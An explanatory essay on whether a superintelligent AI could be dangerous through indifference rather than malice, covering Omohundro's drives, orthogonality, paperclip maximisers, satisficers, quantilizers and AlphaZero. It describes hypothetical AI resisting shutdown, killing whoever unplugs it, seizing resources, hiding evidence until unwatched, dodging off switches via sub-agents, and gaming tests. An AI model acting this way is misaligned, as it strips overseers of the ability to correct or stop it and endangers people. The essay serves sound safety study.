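# Could a superintelligent AI be dangerous without malice? Small gains, resources and instrumental goals

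## The claim that an AI could be dangerous without meaning harm

Some researchers who study long-term AI risk argue that a very capable AI could do enormous harm without any hostility toward people, while pursuing some other goal. They reason that staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, and that the system would take such steps whenever they improved its prospects even slightly. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out early versions of the argument in the 2000s, and campaigners now use it to support a worldwide ban on building AI that outperforms people at everything.

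In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, Omohundro predicted that a robot whose only goal was to play chess would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Being turned off would be one of the worst outcomes by the robot's own standard, because it could play no more chess. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, defines such "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

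*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) takes the example further, with a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, permanently stopping the roboticist becomes a useful step, and "nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder". The robot would also play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro thought the logic very simple. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the self-protection part to friends, while adults in his lecture audiences stood up red in the face to dispute it.

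### Goals, agents and expected utility

In this literature, an *agent* is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on some goal. Omohundro's definition covers neural networks, theorem provers and anything else that behaves this way. A *final goal* is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because it helps with something else. For a chess-playing robot, winning at chess is the final goal and keeping the power on is an instrumental one.

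Omohundro's word "drive" can mislead because it suggests an urge. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns. They do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. The robot could want to survive for the same kind of reason, without fearing death.

The argument concerns agents far more capable than today's chess programs. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a *superintelligence* as a mind far better than the most gifted humans at almost everything, including scientific invention, good judgement and dealing with other people. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't meet this definition because it was good only at chess. Omohundro's robot, unlike Deep Blue, must also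 understand plugs, roboticists and banks.

To say what such an agent would do, Omohundro borrowed a tool from economics. A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. The sum is the action's *expected utility*:

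EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the agent takes *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*. A *maximiser* is an agent that always takes the available action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and that it will either keep running and win 1,000 games or be unplugged and win none. If it leaves its plug alone, there is a 10% chance that someone will pull it, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900. If it bolts the plug to the wall, the chance falls to 1% and the expected utility rises to 990. A robot that maximises expected utility and has only those two options will bolt the plug to the wall. If the bolt would also electrocute a technician, the expected utility would still be 990, because the utility function includes only games won.

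### Malice, indifference and negligence

*Malice* is wanting harm to others for its own sake. A man who poisons his neighbour's dog to make the neighbour grieve is malicious. The grief is his goal, so he fails if the neighbour doesn't grieve.

*Indifference* means giving no weight, for or against, to what happens to others. A mill owner is indifferent in this sense if he knows his waste is fouling villagers' wells downstream and keeps dumping it because dumping is cheap. He wishes the villagers no harm. He would be just as content if they moved away, and he would stop dumping if someone offered him a cheaper way to get rid of the waste.

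A *negligent* person gives weight to other people's interests but fails to take proper care. A tired nurse who mixes up two similar bottles did not want to hurt the patient, and would have checked the label if she had thought of it.

More intelligence would probably have helped the nurse's patient, but it would not help the villagers. The mill owner already knows about the wells, and a cleverer mill owner might only find more profitable things to dump. The argument about superintelligence therefore depends on the machine being indifferent, not on it being malicious or overlooking something. The robot that bolts its plug to the wall, for example, may have predicted the technician's death exactly.

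An AI that is indifferent in this sense has no final goal that includes people's welfare, but it can still pay them close attention. The chess robot has good reason to study the roboticist, who can unplug it. It has no reason to treat the roboticist's death as bad in itself.

### The orthogonality thesis

The *orthogonality thesis*, as Bostrom formulates it, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If this is right, a mind clever enough to outwit everyone would not necessarily see that chess is not worth a human life, though it is natural to assume it would. The name comes from geometry, where a position on one of two axes at right angles does not determine the position on the other.

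Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He leaves aside any richer notion of reason that would require a fully rational being to want sensible things. He allows exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is logically possible, not which goals engineers are likely to produce. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as idealised mathematical constructions and as physically possible machines.

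The danger argument needs something like the orthogonality thesis. Dung observes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that if every superintelligence necessarily had good goals, nobody would need to worry about harm from one. Strictly, the argument needs only the weaker claim that a superintelligence *could* have bad goals, which the orthogonality thesis implies.

Dung considers two objections to it. The first is that moral reasoning is part of intelligence. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon note that people can ask themselves whether their goals make sense, and argue that a superintelligence should be able to do so too. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, so a system that became generally intelligent would tend to learn both. Dung replies that understanding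 morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and have no motive to act on them. It might also be able to revise its goal but decline to, because a revision would usually be a loss when judged by its present goal.

People do revise their goals, but Dung replies that they do not revise the most basic ones, such as breathing and eating, and that machines may differ from people anyway. This reply seems strongest when a system's final goal is already fixed. Railton's suggestion is about what a system acquires while it is still learning, and the distinction between understanding and caring is less decisive there. If superintelligences could be indifferent but hardly ever turned out that way, that would be consistent with the orthogonality thesis but would still greatly weaken the argument that they are dangerous.

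The second objection comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, observed that three views together seem to guarantee that a superintelligence would be moral: that there are objective moral truths, that a good enough mind can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it (moral internalism). None of these views is fringe, and in a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward objective moral truths and about 41% toward internalism.

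Dung grants all three views but denies that they help. He reads internalism as a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that conclusion would not prevent the deaths.

Dung also finds some support for the thesis in how engineers build AI. In *reinforcement learning*, training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, and engineers choose how behaviour is scored. They can train a capable system on almost any scoring rule, even a silly one. Programs trained to play video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely, collecting points without playing the game as its designers intended. Dung concedes that it is an open question whether this carries over to a superintelligence, because the ability to solve a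 wide range of complex real-world problems might be trainable only with some scoring rules.

### From paperclips to the present

The best-known illustration of the thesis is Bostrom's paperclip example, which appears twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom first uses it in discussing motives, writing that it seems perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as it can, and to resist any attempt to change that goal. He considers a superintelligence whose goal is to serve humanity equally possible. Later in the paper, he describes how the paperclip version might come about. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

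The programmers in this story are negligent. The machine does what its goal requires, which endangers people because they live on the raw material it would use. In 2003, Bostrom recommended giving a superintelligence philanthropic values. He thought that building one "with great care, as soon as possible" would probably minimise overall risk, since it could help with other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

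The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, now draws the opposite conclusion from much the same reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, helped write MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which argues that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. It states that this requires no malice or resentment, only that the system be indifferent to human life and much more intelligent than people, who would then matter to it about as much as crabgrass matters to builders. MIRI makes the same point with Stockfish, a leading chess program, which captures pieces because doing so helps it win, not because it hates them.

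In Bostrom's paperclip story, programmers choose a bad goal for the AI. MIRI holds instead that developers cannot reliably install any goal, good or bad, because training shapes a system's behaviour without giving them control over what it ends up pursuing. In its view, the result would more likely be a jumble of goals. According to *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a superintelligence might care about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", none of them best served by people being "happy and alive and free".

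Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some of an AI's behaviour can be foreseen even if its goal can't. They compare AIs to drivers, who are bound for many different places but almost all have to stop for fuel. This idea, called *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

### The argument in five premises

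Written out, the argument runs:

1. The system maximises. Among the actions open to it, it takes the one with the highest expected utility.
2. A maximiser acts on any net expected gain, however small.
3. Resources and survival raise the odds of achieving almost any final goal.
4. The system would pursue resources and survival far enough to harm people.
5. The system would be able to do so, even if people tried to stop it.

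The first three parts of the claim describe how the system chooses, and they would apply equally to a harmless machine. Only the fourth involves people, and it depends on the system being indifferent to them. A system whose final goal gave enough weight to human lives would reject many ways of getting resources, because the harm to people would outweigh the gain. The fifth concerns only the system's ability. MIRI also separates whether a superintelligence would be motivated to wipe people out from whether it could.

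None of the five premises mentions hostility, so pointing out that machines feel no hatred or lust for power does not refute the argument. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* agrees that they feel neither, and attributes the danger to an AI competently pursuing a goal that its developers do not share. A critic has to find fault with at least one of the premises, or with the step from one to the next.

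## Why a maximising system acts on very small expected gains

The second premise, that a maximiser acts on any net expected gain however small, follows almost directly from the definition of a maximiser. Doing nothing is one of the agent's options, so the agent chooses it only when no other option has higher expected utility.

Take an agent whose goal is all or nothing, so that success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. Leaving costs aside, its expected utility is just its probability of success. To compare some further action with doing nothing, it needs only this sum:

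net gain = gain in success probability − added risk of failure − cost

If the net gain is above zero, acting beats doing nothing, so the agent will take either this action or a better one. The sum has no threshold for "enough", so a gain of one in a billion can decide the choice just as a gain of one half can, as long as the risk and cost together are smaller still. The probability of success is also the only thing left to improve. This may be why the Go program AlphaGo seemed to play for certainty of victory rather than a wide margin, as Yudkowsky suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016).

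People seldom act on very small expected gains. Someone who has locked the front door may go back once to check it, but hardly anyone goes back fifty times, even though the fiftieth check might make a burglary very slightly less likely. They would get bored and miss their train. A maximiser that needed to catch a train would also take missing it into account, but it would not necessarily get bored. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, the transcript of a talk at Google, Soares (2017) points out that a programmer could make a system that tires of searching for better actions, but doesn't have to. Whether developers will build very capable systems that maximise so strictly is a separate question.

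### Modest goals that never end

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that giving an agent a modest goal as a precaution might not make it stop. Suppose it is told to make exactly one million paperclips, rather than as many as possible. After making and counting them, it counts again, because the first count could be wrong or its memory of making them could be false. It might go on to build a huge computer to look for some obscure way in which it could have failed.

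A careful reasoner can never be certain that it has succeeded. Each reassuring count multiplies the agent's odds of having failed by some fraction, but no number of such multiplications brings the odds to zero. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher quotes Bostrom as saying that a sensible agent of this kind "would never assign exactly zero probability" to the possibility that it has not yet achieved its goal. If the order was for *at least* a million paperclips, the agent would have reason to keep making more as spares. A target range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million, makes failure less likely, so the agent expects to gain less from checking, but it still expects to gain something.

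Bostrom's 2012 paper describes an agent with an even more modest goal, making 32 paperclips. The agent keeps checking that it has made them only if checking has no relevant downside and no other action has a higher expected utility. If it also had to make 32 staplers, at some point it would do better to stop checking the paperclips and start on the staplers. After making the staplers, it would have both counts to check.

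A check also helps only if the agent can act on what it finds. Bostrom notes that information that will never affect any decision has zero value. An agent that could not replace a faulty paperclip would therefore gain nothing by looking for one, unless it valued certainty for its own sake.

Soares makes the same point with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and then can't stop it. Soares recasts Mickey as a programmer who writes a scoring rule for a full cauldron and has the broom pick actions with high expected scores. Even though extra water earns no extra score, a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and has resources to spare will always look for ways to use them to raise that probability slightly. It fetches more pails in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

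According to Soares, Mickey made two mistakes. He left other things he cared about out of the score, presumably including a dry floor. He also told the broom to make its *expected* score as high as possible, which turned a small job into an endless one. Together these mistakes cause the damage, because anything the score omits has zero weight, so a gain of even a billionth in expected score outweighs any harm to it. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when a system optimises over many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

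Giving a system a limited overall goal does not guarantee safety, because parts of a large system can maximise things of their own, such as efficient use of memory. Soares warns that one of these parts could behave like the broom even if the system as a whole had a limited task.

### How long the checking goes on

Suppose the paperclip agent has finished production and its remaining doubt is 0.001, the same as the broom's. Each check finds and repairs enough faults to remove 90% of the remaining doubt. The first check cuts the doubt from 0.001 to 0.0001, which raises the probability of success by 0.0009. The second raises it by 0.00009, and check number *n* adds 9 × 10^−(n+3). These gains shrink quickly but are all positive, so if checking has no downside, the agent never reaches a point where stopping is better than one more check.

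Now let each check cost one billionth of the value of success.

| Check | Doubt before it | Gain, in billionths | Cost, in billionths | Worth doing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 900,000 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 90,000 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 0.0000001 | 90 | 1 | yes |
| 6 | 0.00000001 | 9 | 1 | yes |
| 7 | 0.000000001 | 0.9 | 1 | no |

The agent stops after six checks, when its doubt is down to one in a billion. Almost any penalty for checking is therefore enough to end the endless recount. Even if the penalty were a thousand times smaller, the agent would do only nine checks.

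This is only limited reassurance, because the example assumes very good checks. If each check removed only 1% of the remaining doubt, the agent would carry out 917 of them, at a penalty of one billionth each. The example also sets no limit on the size of a check, so a single check could involve flattening a city to make room for a better counting machine. Harm to the city's inhabitants, like harm to the technician in the bolted-plug example, would count against the check only if the utility function included them.

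### When the same agent stays idle

The same rule can favour doing nothing. Suppose that taking over a nearby data centre to run a more thorough inspection would raise the agent's probability of success by 0.0005, but would also create a 0.001 chance that people notice, stop the agent and melt down its paperclips. The net change in its probability of success is 0.0005 − 0.001 = −0.0005, so the agent leaves the data centre alone even if taking it over required no effort or resources.

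An agent that starts with a 0.001 doubt that it has achieved its goal can't raise its probability of success by more than 0.001, so a risk of that size would rule out every further action. An agent that has very nearly achieved a limited goal has a lot to lose and little to gain, so it ought to be cautious about anything that people might notice. Omohundro's chess robot differs because a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, which makes doing nothing dangerous too.

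By this argument, the agent would therefore act when doing so takes little effort and carries little risk, and greater capability tends to reduce both. If the agent became good enough at hiding to bring the risk from 0.001 down to 0.0001, the net gain would be +0.0004 and it would take the data centre, even though its goal had not changed. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a superintelligence to hide any evidence that has "even a small chance" of leading a government to intervene against it, until people can no longer interfere. If they are right, good behaviour from a weak or closely watched system would be little evidence of how it would behave once it was powerful and unwatched. This also makes the premise hard to test, since neither a harmless system nor one waiting for a safer opportunity would act.

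Bostrom expects technology to make resources so easy to acquire that even marginal gains are worth pursuing. A superintelligence that could build a self-replicating spacecraft could collect resources across much of the universe by launching just one. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the extra resources to build stronger defences and bigger computers there, and might keep doing so indefinitely despite steeply diminishing returns. However, Bostrom notes that expansion may often not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks such technology or faces rivals of similar power.

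*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a critique from August 2026, objects on different grounds, arguing that no agent, however intelligent, could list everything that might ever get in the way of paperclip production. The agent would then have to find the best way of removing each obstacle in every conceivable circumstance, and there are too many options for any physical computer to work through.

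The critique seems right about a perfect maximiser, but Soares's broom is a more limited agent that searches through actions for as long as its resources allow and takes the best it has found. Such an agent needs to find only one more obstacle worth removing, not a complete list of them. The critique does show that a real agent will miss many small gains, and that at some point searching for the next one will take more resources than the gain is likely to be worth.

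### Settling for good enough

If the problem is that a maximiser has no notion of enough, a designer could try to give it one. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for aiming at an acceptable result instead of the best one. A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any action whose expected result is good enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a simple version that takes the first action it finds above some threshold. With a threshold of 99%, the paperclip agent would stop after making its million paperclips, because it would be 99.9% sure that it had succeeded.

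Bostrom doubts that a satisficer told to be 95% sure of making a million paperclips would be safe. It might not choose a plan that people would find natural. Covering a continent with paperclip factories would also give it a better than 95% chance of success, so it has no reason to rule that plan out. Danaher is unsure about this reply, because it's hard to say how outlandish a possibility has to be before we may ignore it.

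Armstrong has an objection that doesn't rely on outlandish plans. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considers a satisficer that can rewrite its own code. By the standard of any utility function U, a maximiser of U can be expected to do at least as well as a satisficer of U, because the satisficer sometimes settles for less:

E(U, with a maximiser of U at work) ≥ E(U, with a satisficer of U at work)

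Suppose the satisficer needs a complicated strategy to reach its target. It could work out the strategy itself, or it could turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser work it out. If it can easily change its own code, the second option may well be simpler. Armstrong concludes that unless designers ban every variant of this trick, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

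A reader called BruceyB described a case where a satisficer must rewrite itself as a maximiser to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected winnings are ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for the 10, for expected winnings of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets her target.

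Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change anything. That seems correct, so the title of Armstrong's post is a little too strong. A satisficer doesn't generally *want* to become a maximiser, but its goal doesn't rule this out, and the definition doesn't determine which of several acceptable actions it will take. In DeepMind's version, the outcome depends on the order in which the agent considers its options. If "build a maximiser to do this for me" comes up early, the agent accepts it, and the maximiser may keep running long after the satisficer's target has been met.

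Some of the disagreement was about what the agent's target applies to, which in Armstrong's version is *expected* utility. A gamble with one chance in 10^100 of yielding 10^101 paperclips has an expected yield of 10, so a satisficer with a target of 9 would accept it, although it would almost certainly get nothing. One reader proposed giving the agent no credit for any paperclip beyond the ninth. This makes the gamble almost worthless, but it turns the agent into a maximiser with a ceiling on its utility, and Armstrong had already noted that such an agent would obsessively count its paperclips.

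Researchers in machine learning have meanwhile built satisficers that work, on a much smaller scale. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses an algorithm that stops exploring as soon as it finds an action that beats its aspiration level. The setting is a "bandit" problem, in which a program chooses again and again among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies the same algorithm, whose basic rule is:

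value of an action = its share of past trials × (its average reward − the aspiration level)

Suppose two actions have both paid 0.5 on average, and the program has tried A 80 times and B 20 times. If the aspiration level is 0.4, A scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B scores 0.02, so the program stays with A. If the level is 0.6, A scores −0.08 and B scores −0.02, so the program switches to B. It will switch back once it has tried B often enough for B's score to fall as low as A's. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* confirms that exploration doesn't settle when the aspiration level is too high.

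A satisficer stops only if it can reach its target. One that demanded a 99.99999% chance of success in a messy world might search about as persistently as a maximiser. The same paper cites research on foraging animals, which tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to get less than they need and reliable ones when they don't. If artificial satisficers behaved similarly, the ones to worry about would be those just short of their targets.

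### Charging for effort and side effects

A designer could also write penalties into the utility function. In the paperclip example, a penalty of a billionth per check was enough to end the recount. But the designer has to choose the right penalty before knowing what the agent will be able to do. If the penalty were more than 0.0009 per check, the agent wouldn't do even one, and a higher penalty on production could leave the designer with no paperclips. A penalty that is too low allows a great many checks. A penalty on something measurable, such as energy, also weakens as the agent becomes more efficient. Once the agent can run a thousand times as many checks on the same energy, the penalty per check falls to a thousandth of what it was.

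The penalty would also have to cover everything the agent sets in motion. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested capping the energy an AI may use, and added that the cap would "(somehow)" have to include all activity under the AI's control. Including that activity is most of the difficulty, because an agent could keep its own consumption low by building a second machine to do the counting. Soares describes a similar loophole in off switches. A system told to suspend itself when someone presses a button might technically comply after handing its task to another agent it had built.

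There is a mathematical trap here as well. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recalls a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues about extra rewards and penalties of the form

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here φ assigns a number to each situation, *s* is the situation before a step, *s′* is the situation after it, and γ is a discount on the future. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such terms doesn't change the best behaviour. If the agent loses reward for leaving a state and regains it on returning, the two amounts cancel out. Terms like these can speed up learning, but they can't make the agent do less. To do that, a penalty for effort must not be reversed later.

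Penalties for side effects are meant to address Mickey's other mistake, which was leaving things out of the score. Soares lists three related research problems: making a system that doesn't try too hard ("mild optimization"), one that avoids absurd strategies ("conservatism"), and one that avoids large unanticipated consequences ("impact measures"). An impact measure would penalise the broom for flooding the workshop even if Mickey hadn't thought of floods. But every action has some side effects, and filling a cauldron means taking water from somewhere. The designers would have to specify which changes are acceptable, which is much of what they couldn't write down in the first place. Giving human life direct weight in the score might require less detail, if the agent could spare people while giving up very little.

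Another reader in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion thought this difficulty was overblown, and suggested telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. If the AI can't understand "without killing", the reader argued, there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips". That is a fair point about understanding, but Soares, like Dung, separates understanding something from caring about it. For the instruction to work, it would have to become the AI's goal, and the reader conceded that an AI's original goals are not really specified in English.

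The cleaning gridworld study, from October 2026, places a cleaning agent in a small simulated world of squares. The researchers chose how the agent's score differs from the designer's true aim, so they can measure exactly how a constraint on the agent affects that gap. Designers of a superintelligence, however, would mostly have to worry about gaps they hadn't noticed.

### Setting a deadline

*Superintelligence 12* also mentions short time horizons, which would make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable to the agent. A deadline can in principle end the recount. Suppose the broom's goal is for the cauldron to be full at noon. After noon, nothing it does can change whether it succeeded, so the gain from every further action is exactly zero. Even a maximiser with free resources then has no reason to go on. An order to fill the cauldron "as soon as possible" doesn't have this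 effect unless it also specifies that nothing afterwards counts.

Until noon, the broom will still act on any expected gain, however small. It will use every spare minute and bucket, and a more capable agent can do more in a morning. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to prefer fast plans even without a deadline, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century.

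Unlike a deadline, caring less about the distant future doesn't necessarily make an agent stop expanding. Economists often *discount* future benefits, counting each year's benefits as worth a fixed percentage less than the year before's. Resources a hundred million years away would be worth almost nothing now to an agent that did this. But Bostrom points out that the resources it spends to obtain them would also be spent in the future, so their value shrinks by the same factor. If launching one more spacecraft will be worthwhile when the time comes, the launch still has a positive discounted value today.

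Developers can apply a time limit during training too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses *myopic* training, which rewards an agent only for what it does over a short stretch. It cites a 2025 proposal for a coding agent whose training horizon never includes both writing the tests and writing the code. An agent with a longer horizon could learn to write easy tests so that its code would pass. According to DeepMind's paper, myopic training significantly reduces the scope for such gaming, though a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval it receives at each step. A naive version might also produce agents that can't plan far ahead, and long-term planning is a large part of what customers want from them.

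### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way of limiting optimisation with a mathematical guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the work, which Taylor presented at a workshop the following year. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, γ, which assigns a probability to each possible action, such as the probability that a person in the same position would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps only the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to γ. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what a person might do. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

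The guarantee takes only a couple of steps to derive. When the quantilizer throws away everything outside the top fraction *q*, the probabilities of the remaining actions grow by a factor of at most 1/*q*, and all the others fall to zero. So if Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that the action does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

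Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The expected harm from the quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from the base distribution, which is ten times for *q* = 0.1 and a hundred times for *q* = 0.01. The designers don't need to know what the harm is, because this bound holds for any c(a). Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a person told to make money on the stock market would choose a scheme that crashes it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would choose that scheme at most one time in 10,000. A maximiser would choose it every time if the scheme had the highest expected profit.

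This also suggests why a quantilizer might stop once it has made its paperclips. A person who had made a million paperclips might count them twice, but would hardly ever seize a city to count them a third time. MIRI adds that a quantilizer may escape Armstrong's objection to satisficers. Building a maximiser can be an excellent way to reach a target, but not necessarily a good way to choose at random from the better things that people do. If handing over to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will seldom do it.

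A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what is at stake. A text generator can give three answers to a question. Two are ordinary, with a probability of 0.49 each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The other is a "hack" that exploits a flaw in the scoring, with a probability of 0.02 and an acceptability of 0.4. The flawed scores are 0.62 and 0.48 for the ordinary answers and 0.64 for the hack. Over the generator's usual output, higher scores do tend to go with better answers, so the scoring looks sound. Choosing strictly by score nevertheless gives the worst answer every time. Applying Taylor's definition to these numbers gives:

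| How the system chooses | Probability of the hack | Average acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified generator | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 0.40 |

In this example, some optimisation improves the answers, but too much ruins them. The example is meant to reflect reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models. In the paper's model of that method, the trained system multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ), where a larger λ keeps the system closer to the original generator. The hack appears about 4% of the time when λ = 0.1 and about 69% of the time when λ = 0.005. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally for a principled limit on how hard general-purpose AI systems optimise, because strong optimisation of an imperfect goal can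 make results worse by the developer's own standards. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Taylor's guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution, so a limit of ten times the base harm may be tolerable if the distribution describes a careful engineer but not if it describes a reckless one. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when the ordinary actions in the distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem because the factors can multiply. If a harmful plan takes six steps, and the system quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.1, the plan could become up to a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

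The tasks people might most want a superintelligence for are an even harder problem. Suppose only one in a billion of the plans a human researcher might come up with would cure some cancer. A quantilizer would need a *q* of around one billionth to have a good chance of picking one. The guarantee would still hold, but it would allow up to a billion times the expected harm of the human plans, which is too much to reassure anybody.

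Quantilizers can also take a lot of computation to run. A language model offers a natural base distribution, since it already generates roughly what a person might write, but the simplest way to find an answer in its top thousandth is to generate about a thousand answers and keep the best. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses doubt that this method can compete with other approaches, even if it makes a system of a given power safer. DeepMind's paper leaves to further research whether limits on optimisation can be made competitive, and how much performance developers would have to give up for the added safety.

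## What aggressive chess and poker programs show

Some of the strongest game-playing programs come close to being maximisers, with a single numerical goal such as the result of a chess game. People who play against them often find them aggressive.

The best chess and poker programs press small advantages harder than people do, without any hostility. One could argue by analogy that a superintelligence would press its advantages in the world just as hard, because it would outclass people at everything as these programs do at games. The analogy holds only if aggression comes with skill in general, and if what works in a game also works outside it.

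### AlphaZero's sacrifices

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no other knowledge of the game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate, *v*, of the final result. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so

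v ≈ P(win) − P(loss)

The program plays both sides of each game. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates as likely and promising, and favours the moves it has explored most. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the outcome of the search. The adjusted network then guides further games.

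AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, discussed AlphaZero's style in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (*Science*, 2018). He wrote that the conventional wisdom was that machines would approach perfection through endless dry manoeuvring and draws. AlphaZero instead put the activity of its pieces above their number, he wrote, and preferred positions that "to my eye looked risky and aggressive". It would sacrifice a pawn or a piece if the others gained enough freedom to attack. Two chess masters who had analysed thousands of its games said in DeepMind's announcement of the full results that its style was unlike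 that of any traditional chess program.

The scoring helps explain this. Suppose AlphaZero can choose between a quiet move with a 10% chance of winning and no chance of losing, and a sacrifice with a 30% chance of winning and a 5% chance of losing. The quiet move is worth 0.10 and the sacrifice 0.25, so it plays the sacrifice. A person who needed only a draw to win a tournament would play the quiet move.

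Kasparov went further, suggesting that because AlphaZero programs itself, its style "reflects the truth" about chess. This seems too strong. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and Silver and colleagues note that many people believe the starting position is a draw. If so, a dull move and a wild move that both keep the draw are equally good against a perfect opponent. They differ only in how often an imperfect opponent goes wrong, and AlphaZero learned that difference by playing against itself. Its style was also not the only very strong one. By 2022, newer versions of Stockfish, which had borrowed some ideas from AlphaZero but did not use reinforcement learning, were beating programs of AlphaZero's type.

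### How Pluribus learned to bet

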